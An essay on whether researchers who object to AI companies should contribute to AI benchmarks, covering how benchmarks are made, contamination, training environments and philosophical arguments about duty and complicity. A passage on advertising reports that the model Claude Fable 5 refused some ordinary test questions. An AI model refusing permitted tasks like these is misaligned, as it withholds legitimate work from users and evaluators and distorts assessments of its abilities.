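# Whether researchers who oppose AI companies should contribute to their benchmarks

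## How AI benchmarks are made and what companies do with them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI models. The companies that train the most capable models quote benchmark scores when they release a product and track them while they build the next one. Much of the benchmark material comes from mathematicians, biologists, programmers and other specialists outside those companies, who write questions, supply answers and check other people's work, sometimes for pay but often as volunteers.

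Some of these specialists object to what the developers are trying to build, but they disagree about whether they should therefore refuse to help. Some think they must refuse, some think they may refuse but need not, and some contribute because they expect a good public test to serve their own aims. Who is right depends partly on ethics and partly on who writes the benchmarks, who sees the questions, and what a company can do with a set of graded tasks.

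### Benchmarks and evaluations

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and performance metrics that a research community typically chooses as a shared way of comparing models. A task specifies a problem, with an input and a desired output. A metric is the rule for scoring the model's output, usually with a single number. Evaluation is a broader term for any structured test of what a model can or will do, including red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. Every benchmark is an evaluation, but many evaluations have no fixed list of questions.

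Benchmarks rely on a simple method, which Moritz Hardt describes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems as a trick of splitting data in two. Model builders may do anything they like with the training set, then compete on the test set. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep the test set secret. They put it on the internet instead, and Hardt thinks they got away with it mostly by luck.

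### One task from draft to retirement

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, illustrates the stages a task goes through. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, ran it with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing to developers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were collected.

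For *Humanity's Last Exam*, specialists such as chemists wrote questions with one definite answer that a program could check. The organisers put each question to several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Of more than 70,000 submissions, about 13,000 passed this step and went to reviewers with graduate degrees, who scored them against a rubric and suggested changes. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers accepted or rejected the remaining questions. According to Scale Labs' web page for the benchmark, after publication members of the public reported errors for a bounty, and the organisers removed questions that a model could answer with a quick web search.

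The organisers published most of the accepted questions and kept back a private set of equal difficulty. A holdout set like this consists of tasks or answers hidden from developers, so that others can check a score. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, its developers have probably fitted it to the public ones, on purpose or by accident.

A second model scores the answers automatically by comparing them with the key. When the exam first appeared, the models tested scored below 10%. Companies report scores of this kind in their release announcements. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, has a section on performance and reports improvements in coding, reasoning and vision. The press repeats such claims quickly. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on the technology site VentureBeat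 less than an hour after the announcement, reported new high scores on third-party benchmarks.

Benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best models score so close together that the differences could be due to chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 60 benchmarks. It divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. Its saturation index, exp(−R²), runs from near 0, when the top scores are clearly different, to 1, when they are indistinguishable. The standard error of a single score s is √(s(1−s)/m), where m is the square root of the number of questions. Using the square root keeps very large benchmarks from dominating the results. On a test of 2,500 questions, a best score of 90% and a fifth-best score of 80% give an index of about 0.14. If the fifth-best score rises to 88%,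 the index rises to about 0.90. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher.

Akhtar and colleagues also found less saturation in expert-curated benchmarks than in others of comparable age, although age differences between the groups make the comparison shaky. If the finding holds, specialist labour does much to keep a benchmark useful, and objectors can withhold that labour. Specialist labour also goes into upkeep. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety updated a rolling version of Humanity's Last Exam, in which harder questions from the holdout set replaced some easy ones.

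### Contamination and the trouble with secrecy

A model's benchmark score can rise without any gain in ability if its training data contains test material, a problem called contamination. OpenAI documents a case in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public software projects, each with tests that fail before the repair and should pass after it. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each bug. Each of the three could reproduce the original human repair, or the exact wording of the problem, for at least some bugs. The developers need not have cheated, because they train on the open web, which includes the code and discussion of it. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

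Holdout sets are the obvious remedy, but they leak in a way that human exams do not. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that anyone who tests a commercial model has to send it the full question, which the developer can log. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract-reasoning puzzles, declined to give Claude Fable 5 its verified tests because Anthropic's data-retention rule would have exposed the private questions. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

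Keeping a benchmark private may not protect it from saturation either. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 they studied were private, so the evidence is thin.

### Test sets and training environments

A training environment is a set of automatically graded tasks used to train a model, plus whatever the model needs to attempt them, such as a file system or a copy of a website. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. In their account, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that successful strategies become more likely.

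The same task can therefore be used for benchmarking or training. An evaluator can benchmark a model on one of the software bugs described above by running the model on it and recording whether the tests pass, which leaves the model unchanged. A developer can train the model on the same bug by running it 64 times and using the scores to update its weights. A third use is to pick one good solution and train the model to imitate it.

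A benchmark is most impressive when every model fails it, but a training task that every attempt fails is useless, because there is no success to reinforce. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%. They also noted that impossible tasks become learnable as a model improves, so questions that stump every model today may be good training material in a year.

Most commercial demand is for training tasks. An employee of one supplier said there were perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for these as for benchmarks. Most tasks sold for $200 to $2,000 each, and exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Writing training tasks takes the same skills as writing benchmarks, and one researcher at a newer AI company thought the best task writers were probably "the people who create benchmarks that actually get used."

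### Four uses and the access each one needs

Developers can put a benchmark to four uses. What they need from the people who hold the questions varies a good deal.

| Use | What the developer needs | Can the questions stay secret from the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding research | Questions and a grader, to run again and again on unfinished models | Only if an outsider runs each test, which slows the work |
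| Training | Tasks with an automatic grader, or worked solutions to imitate | No |
| Advertising | A score, and a benchmark that customers trust | Yes, if an outsider runs the test |
| Assessing risk | Evidence about a dangerous ability or a safeguard; an outside tester needs access to the model | Yes, with the same precaution |

*Successful language model evals*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, describes how benchmarks guide research. Wei, who wrote it after building benchmarks at Google, argued that a key job of a team's leader is to dictate which benchmark the team should optimise, and called good benchmarks "the objective function for AI researchers". Wei also wanted a benchmark to have at least 1,000 examples, so that scores do not fluctuate too much between saved versions of a model.

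A rough score is good enough for that purpose. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites an experiment in which researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models' ranking stayed almost the same. Koyejo argues that a benchmark can show which models are better without showing that a system is safe to release. A team that misreads a score while building a model wastes its own training run, whereas a regulator or company that wrongly passes a finished system puts members of the public at risk who had no part in the measurement.

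Advertising requires less access than any other use. Hardt observes that chief executives tell shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. What such a result means can depend on how the test was run and scored. Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions, and on some tests an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them in its place. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8's answers counted, but its standing dropped significantly when testers scored the refusals as failures.

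In risk assessment, an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests developers' models without being part of a developer, may hold the questions and have to ask for access to the model, sometimes before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says such tests can confirm a developer's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. The report Anthropic published with Mythos 5.2 includes a test by METR, an independent evaluator, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Eriksson and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Even so, Brundage and colleagues (2026) judged that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

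The uses overlap. Companies routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores in release announcements, and OpenAI also tracked such coding abilities as part of its framework for severe risks. Someone who writes a task for one purpose cannot be sure that companies won't use it for another.

### Ways of contributing

People who say they "work on benchmarks" may be doing any of five things, some of which leave them far more control than others.

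People most often join a large public project by writing tasks unpaid. Humanity's Last Exam drew nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. Its $500,000 prize fund paid $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, so most accepted questions earned their writers no money. Everyone who had a question accepted could be a co-author, and *Nature* later published the work as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), with the contributors listed as a named consortium.

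Specialists can also write tasks for a fee, usually through a data company such as Mercor, Surge or Turing. These contributors may know the least about where their work goes. Barber and Denain found that even the companies that sell training environments cannot always see how customers use them.

Researchers can build a public benchmark without an AI developer's permission or money. Ravi, in a set of notes on AI evaluation, describes such a benchmark as a way to organise a complaint about current models. Researchers publish a test that shows a weakness, the developer works on the weakness, and the next model scores better. A company can still take up independent work later. For example, OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by hiring software engineers to sift an existing public benchmark.

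Testing models under agreement with a developer lets the evaluator see things that outsiders can't, but the developer helps set the terms. Lending a name or a quotation takes the least effort. The launch page for Claude Fable 5, for instance, carried feedback that Anthropic had gathered from early-access customers. A single project can also combine different kinds of contribution, as with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI.

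### Two groups of objectors

Some objectors fear that developers may cause a catastrophe by building systems that people cannot control, or that put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people. They want the most capable models to arrive later or not at all, and their main worry about benchmarks is that they could speed up development. A developer may use a benchmark to find out what its models lack, and the graded tasks may help it fix those weaknesses. This concern extends in part to safety benchmarks, since Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on them correlate strongly with general ability. Yet people with this fear also build benchmarks; the Center for AI Safety, for example, helped create Humanity's Last Exam.

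Other objectors care more about what the industry is already doing. They point to lost or degraded work, the power of a few companies over knowledge and public life, and the electricity and water that data centres consume. Hardt defends benchmarks as a driver of progress but accepts much of their case. He says that large labelled datasets have extracted labour from a marginalised workforce that saw little of the gains, and that benchmarks give big technology companies a structural advantage. Eriksson and colleagues report a related criticism from the social sciences, that benchmarks seem only to measure the world but also help shape it, because developers train and adjust models with the scores in mind.

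Researchers may object to Humanity's Last Exam for reasons that barely overlap. One who fears an AI catastrophe may ask whether its 2,500 expert questions hasten the arrival of a system that can do expert science. A historian with no view on catastrophe may object that colleagues gave away their knowledge to companies that sell a substitute for it, and that questions with one checkable answer poorly represent what historians do.

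Resolving one complaint can leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Fair pay for contributors would address part of the complaint about labour but would not slow AI development. Keeping questions secret would make it harder to train on the test, which should please those who fear acceleration, but fewer people would then control how AI is measured. Truong and colleagues warn that an organisation that both writes a private benchmark and sells services to developers may subtly shape the test to suit its clients.

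## The argument that opponents owe the industry no help

Suppose an AI developer asks a number theorist to write twenty hard problems for a benchmark. The number theorist thinks the developer should not be building its AI systems at all, and refuses. The simplest defence of this refusal has three steps.

1. Nobody has a duty to advance an end that they reject on moral grounds.
2. A benchmark advances the developers' end, which is to build AI models that can do more and more of what people do.
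3. So a researcher who rejects that end does nothing wrong by declining to contribute.

The second step requires only that developers benefit from the benchmark, and publicity is enough. Harris, in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, complains that results on the International Mathematical Olympiad and similar tests won wide and favourable publicity for exaggerated industry predictions. It is harder to say whether benchmarks also make AI arrive sooner, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because if nobody owes the developers help, it doesn't matter how much that help would speed them up.

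This argument is harder to apply to benchmarks that assess risk. A virologist who opposes building more powerful models may still want to know whether current ones can help someone make a pathogen. The developer wants to know this too, so the virologist needs another reason to refuse, such as that the developer could also train on the questions.

### Permitted, required or wise

The clearest published statements go further than step 3. Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, argues in *The AI dissenter viewpoint* that mathematicians have a moral obligation to resist AI companies and avoid collaborating with them. He counts benchmarking as collaboration because it feeds hype about AI, "even if all we offer is a sober assessment" of what the models cannot do. Lebovici (2026), in *How dare you?*, reaches a similar conclusion from climate science, calling it "irresponsible and immoral" to contribute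 to collections of problems that help big technology companies develop their algorithms. Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, argues for "total opposition" to AI in mathematics and wants mathematicians to use their intellectual authority against its development.

All three think that refusing is required. This is a much stronger claim than that refusing is permitted, which would leave a colleague who contributes free of blame. In *News, rumors, gossip*, Harris reports hearing at a conference in August 2026 that at least five young participants thought anyone who chose to work with the AI labs deserved shaming. That attitude makes sense only if those colleagues had a duty to refuse.

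Writers in related disputes over AI have explicitly given people permission to object or disengage. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), quotes a writer who tells English teachers under pressure to adopt AI that "you are allowed to object". The programmer Glyph wrote *I Think I’m Done Thinking About genAI For Now* partly to give other worn-out sceptics permission to drop the subject. An objector who declines to write a benchmark needs the same kind of permission, though neither Bender nor Glyph was writing about benchmarks.

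Whether refusing is wise is also a separate question, because it depends on what the refusal achieves. Bender thinks each refusal makes the next one easier, both for the person refusing and for others. Chu concedes that the dissenter's position is unrealistic and unlikely to succeed, but holds it anyway because how easy an action is has no bearing on whether it is right. Someone can therefore believe they are required to refuse even if they expect refusing to achieve nothing.

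A researcher can also believe that refusing is permissible but pointless. In *More thoughts on benchmarks*, Harris describes meeting colleagues at a 2025 algebraic geometry conference who had helped design benchmarks "to industry specifications", without much enthusiasm. One wanted to see "how the sausage is made". Another compared AI to a bulldozer and thought it better to perch on top than to stand in the way. Harris calls this "progressive defeatism", a retreat in the hope of saving some fragments of what mathematicians value. Neither colleague claimed to owe the industry anything, so the disagreement was about strategy.

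### Kant on other people's ends

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known account of why people have a duty to help each other. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that someone who resolved never to help others could not consistently want everyone to live by that rule, because they will eventually need help too. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he described this duty as making other people's ends one's own, provided those ends are not immoral. Without that condition, the duty would sometimes require helping people do wrong.

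An objector who thinks the developers' end is immoral will naturally appeal to this condition. But the condition depends on whether the end is in fact immoral, and the objector may be wrong about that. Chu and Weinreich both compare AI development to the Manhattan Project, while a developer's employee might answer that the aim is to cure diseases. If objectors could refuse only once this dispute was settled, the permission to refuse would be of little use now.

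Kant's duty to help leaves opponents free to refuse, because it is an imperfect duty. A perfect duty requires a definite act, such as keeping a promise or repaying a debt, while an imperfect duty requires people to adopt a general aim and leaves them room to choose whom to help, how, and how much. A mathematician with ten spare hours a month might tutor schoolchildren, referee papers or write benchmark problems. An AI developer who gets none of those hours has no grounds for complaint, even if the developer's aims are admirable. Kant also had in mind people in need, and a company that can pay for expert work is not a central case.

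Scholars disagree about how much freedom Kant gives people to decline to help others. Thomas Hill reads him as sometimes letting people decline just because they would rather do something else, while Marcia Baron reads him more strictly. Even on the stricter reading, someone who does a fair amount for other people may turn down a request to contribute to an AI company's benchmark.

The first step can therefore rest on the more modest principle that nobody has a duty to help a particular party with a particular project unless something special creates one. On this version, objectors' moral views explain why they refuse, but they would be permitted to refuse even without those views. A promise or a job could create a special duty, so a researcher who has agreed to review a set of questions, or who works for a public body that tests AI models, is not as free to refuse as a stranger is.

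Another argument for the same conclusion is that contributing may be supererogatory, meaning good to do but not wrong to leave undone. In "Saints and Heroes" (1958), the philosopher J. O. Urmson gave the example of a doctor who volunteers to work in a plague-stricken city. The volunteer deserves praise, but the doctors who stay at home have not failed in their duty. Somebody who thinks benchmarks do the public a great deal of good could likewise see contributing as praiseworthy but optional. To show that an objector must contribute, they would have to argue that the good is so large, and the effort so small, that holding back is wrong.

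Peter Singer's "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972) defends the principle that people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. By that standard, researchers would have a duty to do an afternoon's work that appreciably lowered the risk of a catastrophe, whoever asked for it. If the work raised the risk, the same principle would count against doing it. Someone who accepts the principle therefore needs to know what effect benchmarks have before agreeing that opponents of AI companies may refuse to contribute.

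### "Build the test yourself"

People who doubt AI models are often challenged to build a test that shows what the models can't do. This challenge reflects a fair complaint. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* accuses critics of changing what "intelligent" means, so that a machine must reason as humans do as well as match their results.

The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman put a friendlier version of this challenge to Peter Sarnak, his doctoral supervisor. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) recounts that Sarnak had said AI successes on olympiad problems revealed more about the competitions than about the machines, and Tsimerman asked what AI would have to do before Sarnak took it seriously. Sarnak later proposed giving an AI prover the Ramanujan conjecture (a famous statement in number theory, proved in the 1970s with a great deal of theory)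 as Ramanujan wrote it, with no outside data or theory, and asking whether the conjecture is true. He expects the prover to fail. The proposal fits in a few lines and gives developers almost nothing to train on, so a critic can answer the challenge without contributing to a benchmark.

How much a critic has to prove depends on what the critic claims. A critic who says only that a system hasn't been shown to work doesn't need to test it. Bender puts the burden on sellers and researchers, arguing that anyone who calls their work "AI" should have to make clear why it isn't slop. Similarly, in medicine, the company that wants to sell a drug has to run the trials, and patients don't have to prove that it fails.

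But a critic who says "No model can do this" has made a claim and owes some evidence for it. Claims like this also go out of date. In *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson, 2025), an online discussion among people who work on computer-checked proofs, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in January 2025 that language models could not do mathematics beyond undergraduate level with reasonable accuracy. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 software agents had produced in 88 hours.

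Other critics accept that the models work and object to them for that reason. Chu calls the reassurance that models are still weak at some parts of mathematics "unconvincing." Weinreich opens with an AI system called Danus, which wrote a proof equivalent to the one in a mathematician's unreleased paper without having seen the paper. Telling either of them to build a test would not address their objection.

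Bender also replies that some of the tests people ask for cannot exist. Bender wrote *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* with Inioluwa Deborah Raji and others, and Martin (2022) summarises a talk on it in *AI off the Rails*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms sort things into arbitrary categories, and a door to the outside accounts for whatever is missing. The paper argues that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same flaw. They lack construct validity, meaning that they do not measure what their makers claim. Researchers pick tasks for which data is available, then treat success on those tasks as progress towards general intelligence. In a debate covered in the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, Bender again pointed out that a benchmark is always a selection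 from a larger world.

If that is right, a critic who fails to produce a test of general intelligence has failed at something nobody can do. But then neither a high score nor a low one can establish whether a model has general ability. The argument also doesn't excuse a critic with a narrow claim, such as that models mistranslate a certain legal term, from producing a test. According to Martin, Bender wants benchmarks tied to a specific task and dataset, and a test of that legal term would be one.

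The challenge can also become an endless job. Glyph describes reporting bad results and being told that the free model was the wrong one, that the paid model should have come from another company, or that only an agent would do, not a chatbot. Glyph finds this maddening but admits to having little experience with the tools. The job is endless partly because the advice to try a newer model is often correct. A critic who accepts the challenge once has to keep accepting it, and nobody has a duty to do that.

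Some objectors write benchmark questions anyway. Harris published "My benchmark" in instalments in the newsletter *Silicon Reckoner* in 2025. Harris chose questions that might interest mathematicians in their own right and promised to replace any that were solved before the following year's deadline.

### Unpaid work

Objectors also complain that benchmarks depend on experts who get little or nothing for their work. In the *Open open benchmarks* thread, the AI researcher Jason Rute said that some people think payment creates strange incentives, while others think it is exploitative not to pay. Rute could not find anyone to translate MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, into the language of the proof checker Coq. The last time it came up, somebody replied that a team should get paid to do it properly.

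By Epoch AI's figures, the prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam averages $200 a question, which is the bottom of the price range that Barber and Denain found for most commercial training tasks. The comparison is rough. Most accepted questions won no prize, so the average overstates what a typical question earned, but commercial prices also overstate what writers are paid, because a supplier has to cover more than the writer's fee.

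Companies can also appropriate a profession's prestige. Bender argues that OpenAI did this when it promoted ChatGPT Health as made in consultation with 260 physicians, who together annotated 600,000 model outputs. Chu adds that developers trained their models on papers and textbooks whose authors meant them for humanity at large, and that these models now threaten the authors' jobs. In Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*, Ochigame raises the related issue of consent, objecting that companies use the work of mathematicians who never intended to contribute to AI.

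Academics also referee papers without pay, but they do it for colleagues who will referee for them in turn. A developer who uses volunteers' questions to improve a commercial product offers them no such exchange, though a benchmark that everyone can use comes closer to one. Either way, it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to work for a company without pay.

The complaint does not extend much further than that. A developer could answer much of it by paying well, but an objector who fears a catastrophe would have the same reason to refuse whether the developer offered a thousand dollars a problem or nothing. Payment also creates problems. Weinreich attacks First Proof, a project in which mathematicians assess AI-written proofs, because the companies under assessment funded it and their donations went towards research grants for the referees. Ericson wanted open benchmarks free of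 confidentiality agreements, and wrote, "There's no money in it, but that would be the point."

### The public's claim on experts

The public may have a better claim to researchers' help than developers do. Specialists can judge things that nobody else can, and many trained and work at public expense. If chemists don't say whether a model's chemistry is sound, everyone else has to rely on the company selling the model. Daniel Spielman, a professor at Yale, says in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that people at the companies write almost all the papers about using language models, and that the result "comes across as a bit of an advertisement".

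On this view, experts have a special duty to inform the public, and an objector who stays silent breaches it. Collas (2026) invokes such a duty by quoting the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians on AI, which says that mathematicians "have a responsibility to support serious science journalism" and to explain AI-assisted results in public. An ordinary duty to help lets people choose when and how much to help, but this duty may not. For example, a doctor who discovers that the town well is contaminated can't justify keeping quiet by saying she has already done enough for charity that month.

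Many objectors accept the duty but deny that it requires them to write benchmarks. They can criticize the industry in public without giving developers graded tasks. Chu lists public essays and interviews among the ways to oppose the industry. Harris (2026) writes in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the decision to co-author the Leiden Declaration came from a worry that industry publicity, which the press repeats uncritically, distorts what mathematics is for. A commenter on Harris's *News, rumors, gossip* who has experience of the AI labs recommended public criticism of hype as one of the more productive things activists could do.

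Researchers can even test a product without offering to improve it. In *Are Large Language Models Our Limit Case?*, Klein recalls that Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found high error rates for women, especially women with darker skin. Buolamwini used the results to call for a ban on facial recognition rather than propose better training data, expecting that better software would mean more surveillance of Black and brown people.

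The audit also shows how hard it is to inform people without helping the companies. Once the companies knew where their programs failed, they could fix them, and in 2019 Raji and Buolamwini reported that new versions made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. An essay can have a similar effect. A mathematician who says that models fail at a certain kind of proof will convince more people by printing examples, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) warns that AI systems can read, and developers may train on, anything a mathematician posts. Still, five examples in an essay are far less useful to a developer than thousands of problems with an automatic grader.

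An expert's words can also become advertising. Buzzard told the journal *Science* that if AI could get anywhere on the FrontierMath problems, it would be "game over for mathematicians". OpenAI then announced a score of 25%. In the *Open open benchmarks* thread Buzzard, who by then knew that OpenAI had paid for the problems, called the affair a publicity stunt and felt "tricked" into helping. Chu fears this kind of outcome when warning that even sober assessments add to hype. Applied without exception, though, the warning would also count against the essays and interviews that Chu recommends. The objector has to distinguish commenting on a company's results from helping to produce them, and Buzzard's remark was very close to the line between the two.

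Informing the public can't be separated from helping the industry when only a test can answer the public's question. An essay can't settle whether a new model would noticeably improve a novice's chances of making a pathogen, so somebody has to write the tasks and run them. If only a few dozen people know enough to do so, and the others have declined, an objector's duty to inform may become a duty to help with that test. The objector could insist on working for a government body or an independent evaluator, in which case the developer would learn less, but still something.

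Outside such cases, researchers who haven't promised to contribute and whose jobs don't require it may decline to write, answer or grade benchmark tasks, and they owe the developer no substitute. Being free to refuse doesn't determine whether contributing is right. It might still be wrong, or it might serve an objector's aims better than refusing would.

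## The argument that contributing makes a researcher complicit

Some opponents of AI companies think contributing to a benchmark is wrong. The mathematician J. Polak says so in an essay, *FrontierMath* (2025), about the hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected with OpenAI's money. Polak calls the benchmark "extremely dangerous" because it gives developers an attractive target, which motivates them to make their models more capable.

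Polak rejects the defence that people need to study AI to make it safe. He or she thinks companies want AI to be just safe enough for people to put up with it, and that benchmarks encourage the kind of regulation that lets large corporations work AI further into daily life. Polak wants a ban on all development of AI and machine learning. Polak also accuses the mathematicians who wrote the problems of "a complete lack of wisdom", and criticises academics for amusing themselves with abstract ideas while taking no responsibility for how others use them.

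This is a condemnation more than an argument. Polak offers no evidence that benchmarks speed up development, and doesn't explain why someone who wrote a handful of problems should share the blame for what a developer does. That person trained no model and may dislike the developer as much as Polak does. Philosophers use the word "complicity" for moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits, and theories of complicity can supply the missing steps:

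1. The developer's project is wrong.
2. Writing benchmark tasks contributes to it.
3. People who knowingly contribute to a wrong share responsibility for it, and need a good reason to do so.
4. So a researcher without a good enough reason ought to refuse.

The complicity argument fails if the researcher is mistaken in thinking that the developer is doing wrong, because then there is nothing to be complicit in. The argument that nobody owes the industry any help does not depend on the developer doing wrong.

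An invented example will make the theories easier to compare. Nora, a mathematician, believes an AI developer is recklessly building systems that nobody will be able to control. A nonprofit asks her to write problems for a benchmark. She knows the developer paid for the benchmark and will receive every question and answer. She writes 3 of the 300 problems, for no fee, because she enjoys the work and expects the models to fail. We will assume for now that Nora is right about the developer.

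### Three ways to judge Nora

Nora might reasonably say that her three problems made no difference. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of questions. That is 2.89 percentage points with 300 questions and 2.90 with 297, so nobody using the benchmark would notice if her problems were missing.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000) partly to explain why this kind of defence fails. Large groups cause many of the worst harms, and each member can often say truthfully that the harm would have happened without them. People ordinarily assume that they are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could control whether it happened. Kutz points out that, on this assumption, nobody is accountable for what people do together.

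Peter Levine's blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. About 1,000 planes and 8,000 crewmen took part, and 999 planes would have killed just as many people. Kutz holds the crews accountable anyway. Under his "complicity principle", people are accountable for a wrong that others do if they intentionally take part in it, however little difference they make. Levine would not accuse each crewman of homicide, but thinks the crews owe a kind of regret and self-scrutiny that someone at home in Iowa does not.

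For Kutz, then, it matters what Nora intentionally took part in. She certainly took part in making a benchmark, but it is less clear that she took part in building dangerous AI. Kutz describes a bank robbery in which the driver knows he is helping with some kind of robbery, while a gun dealer sells one of the robbers a shotgun without checking the buyer's police record. A prosecutor who says "they" robbed the bank can easily include the driver, but including the dealer is doubtful. Nora is like the driver if the benchmark is a stage in the developer's plan and she means to do her part in that plan. She is more like the dealer if she merely supplies problems that the developer finds useful. Since she hopes the models will fail, the dealer seems the better comparison, and Kutz's principle doesn't clearly condemn her.

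If Nora did join the plan, however, she couldn't excuse herself by showing that her help was useless. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, discusses the US government lawyers whose memoranda gave legal cover for the abuse of prisoners after September 2001. He considers them complicit, although much of the abuse would probably have happened without the memoranda. He also discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard some men planning to rob a liquor store and went to stand lookout without telling them. The court found that Larkin arrived too late to be an accomplice to the burglary. Kutz argues that if he had come in time, he would have been an accomplice even if the burglars had never needed a warning. In his view, help has to be of a kind that could have contributed to the wrong, but it need not actually have done so. By that standard, a problem that sits unused in a holdout set still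 counts as help, because it could have been used.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity more narrowly but make it easier to incur. Their *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) distinguishes many ways of being involved in other people's wrongdoing. A later summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), explains that people who commit a wrong together are joint wrongdoers, each fully responsible, while complicity is a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The contribution must be causal or potentially causal, and contributors must make it knowingly, but they need not join in the act or want it to succeed. Nora contributed knowingly, so on this account she is complicit, and the remaining question is how much blame she deserves.

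Lepora and Goodin make this depend on four things: how bad the wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for contributing, how large the contribution is or might be, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Joseph Reagle's notes on the book, *What is complicity?*, give the formula as

blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S),

where R stands for responsibility, B for badness, C for contribution and S for shared purpose. A contribution counts for more if it comes close to the harm in the chain of causes. Someone who fires a rifle in an assassination contributes more than the person who obtained it.

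Catholic moral theologians start from intention when they judge complicity. Alphonsus Liguori gave the standard definitions in the eighteenth century, using terms he took from earlier writers, according to Flannery (2021) in *Avoiding illicit connection with evil*. Formal cooperation, as Catholic Bridge quotes Liguori, "concurs in the bad will of the other" and is always sinful. Material cooperation assists the bad action without sharing the intention behind it. A getaway driver who wants the robbery to succeed cooperates formally, while a taxi driver who guesses his passenger's plan but wants only the fare cooperates materially.

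Material cooperation is sometimes permissible, depending on how closely the help is connected to the wrong and how good the reason for helping is. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2013) gives examples involving acts that the Catholic Church considers wrong. A pharmacy technician who brings an abortion pill to a patient's room is a proximate cooperator, and a janitor who cleans a laboratory where he knows in vitro fertilisation takes place is a remote one. Both need a "proportionate reason", meaning a good to achieve or an evil to avoid that is important enough to justify the help. Someone who sees nothing wrong with either procedure can still use the distinction between proximate and remote cooperation.

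Nora doesn't want the developer to succeed, so her cooperation is material. It is also fairly remote, because other people have to run the benchmark and train or adjust a model before any harm occurs. She still needs a better reason than enjoying the work. Showing that the models fail might be a good enough reason if the public would learn something new from it.

### Changing one fact at a time

Some invented numbers can illustrate how Lepora and Goodin's formula behaves. Suppose the wrong has a badness of 10 and Nora has full responsibility, scored as 1. Her contribution is 3 problems out of 300, or 0.01, and she doesn't share the developer's purpose. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

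| Nora's situation | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| She doesn't know who the sponsor is, but should have asked | 0.3 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| The developer never sees the questions or answers | 1 | 10 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.04 |
| She receives a fee | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |
| She wants the developer to succeed | 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 2.10 |

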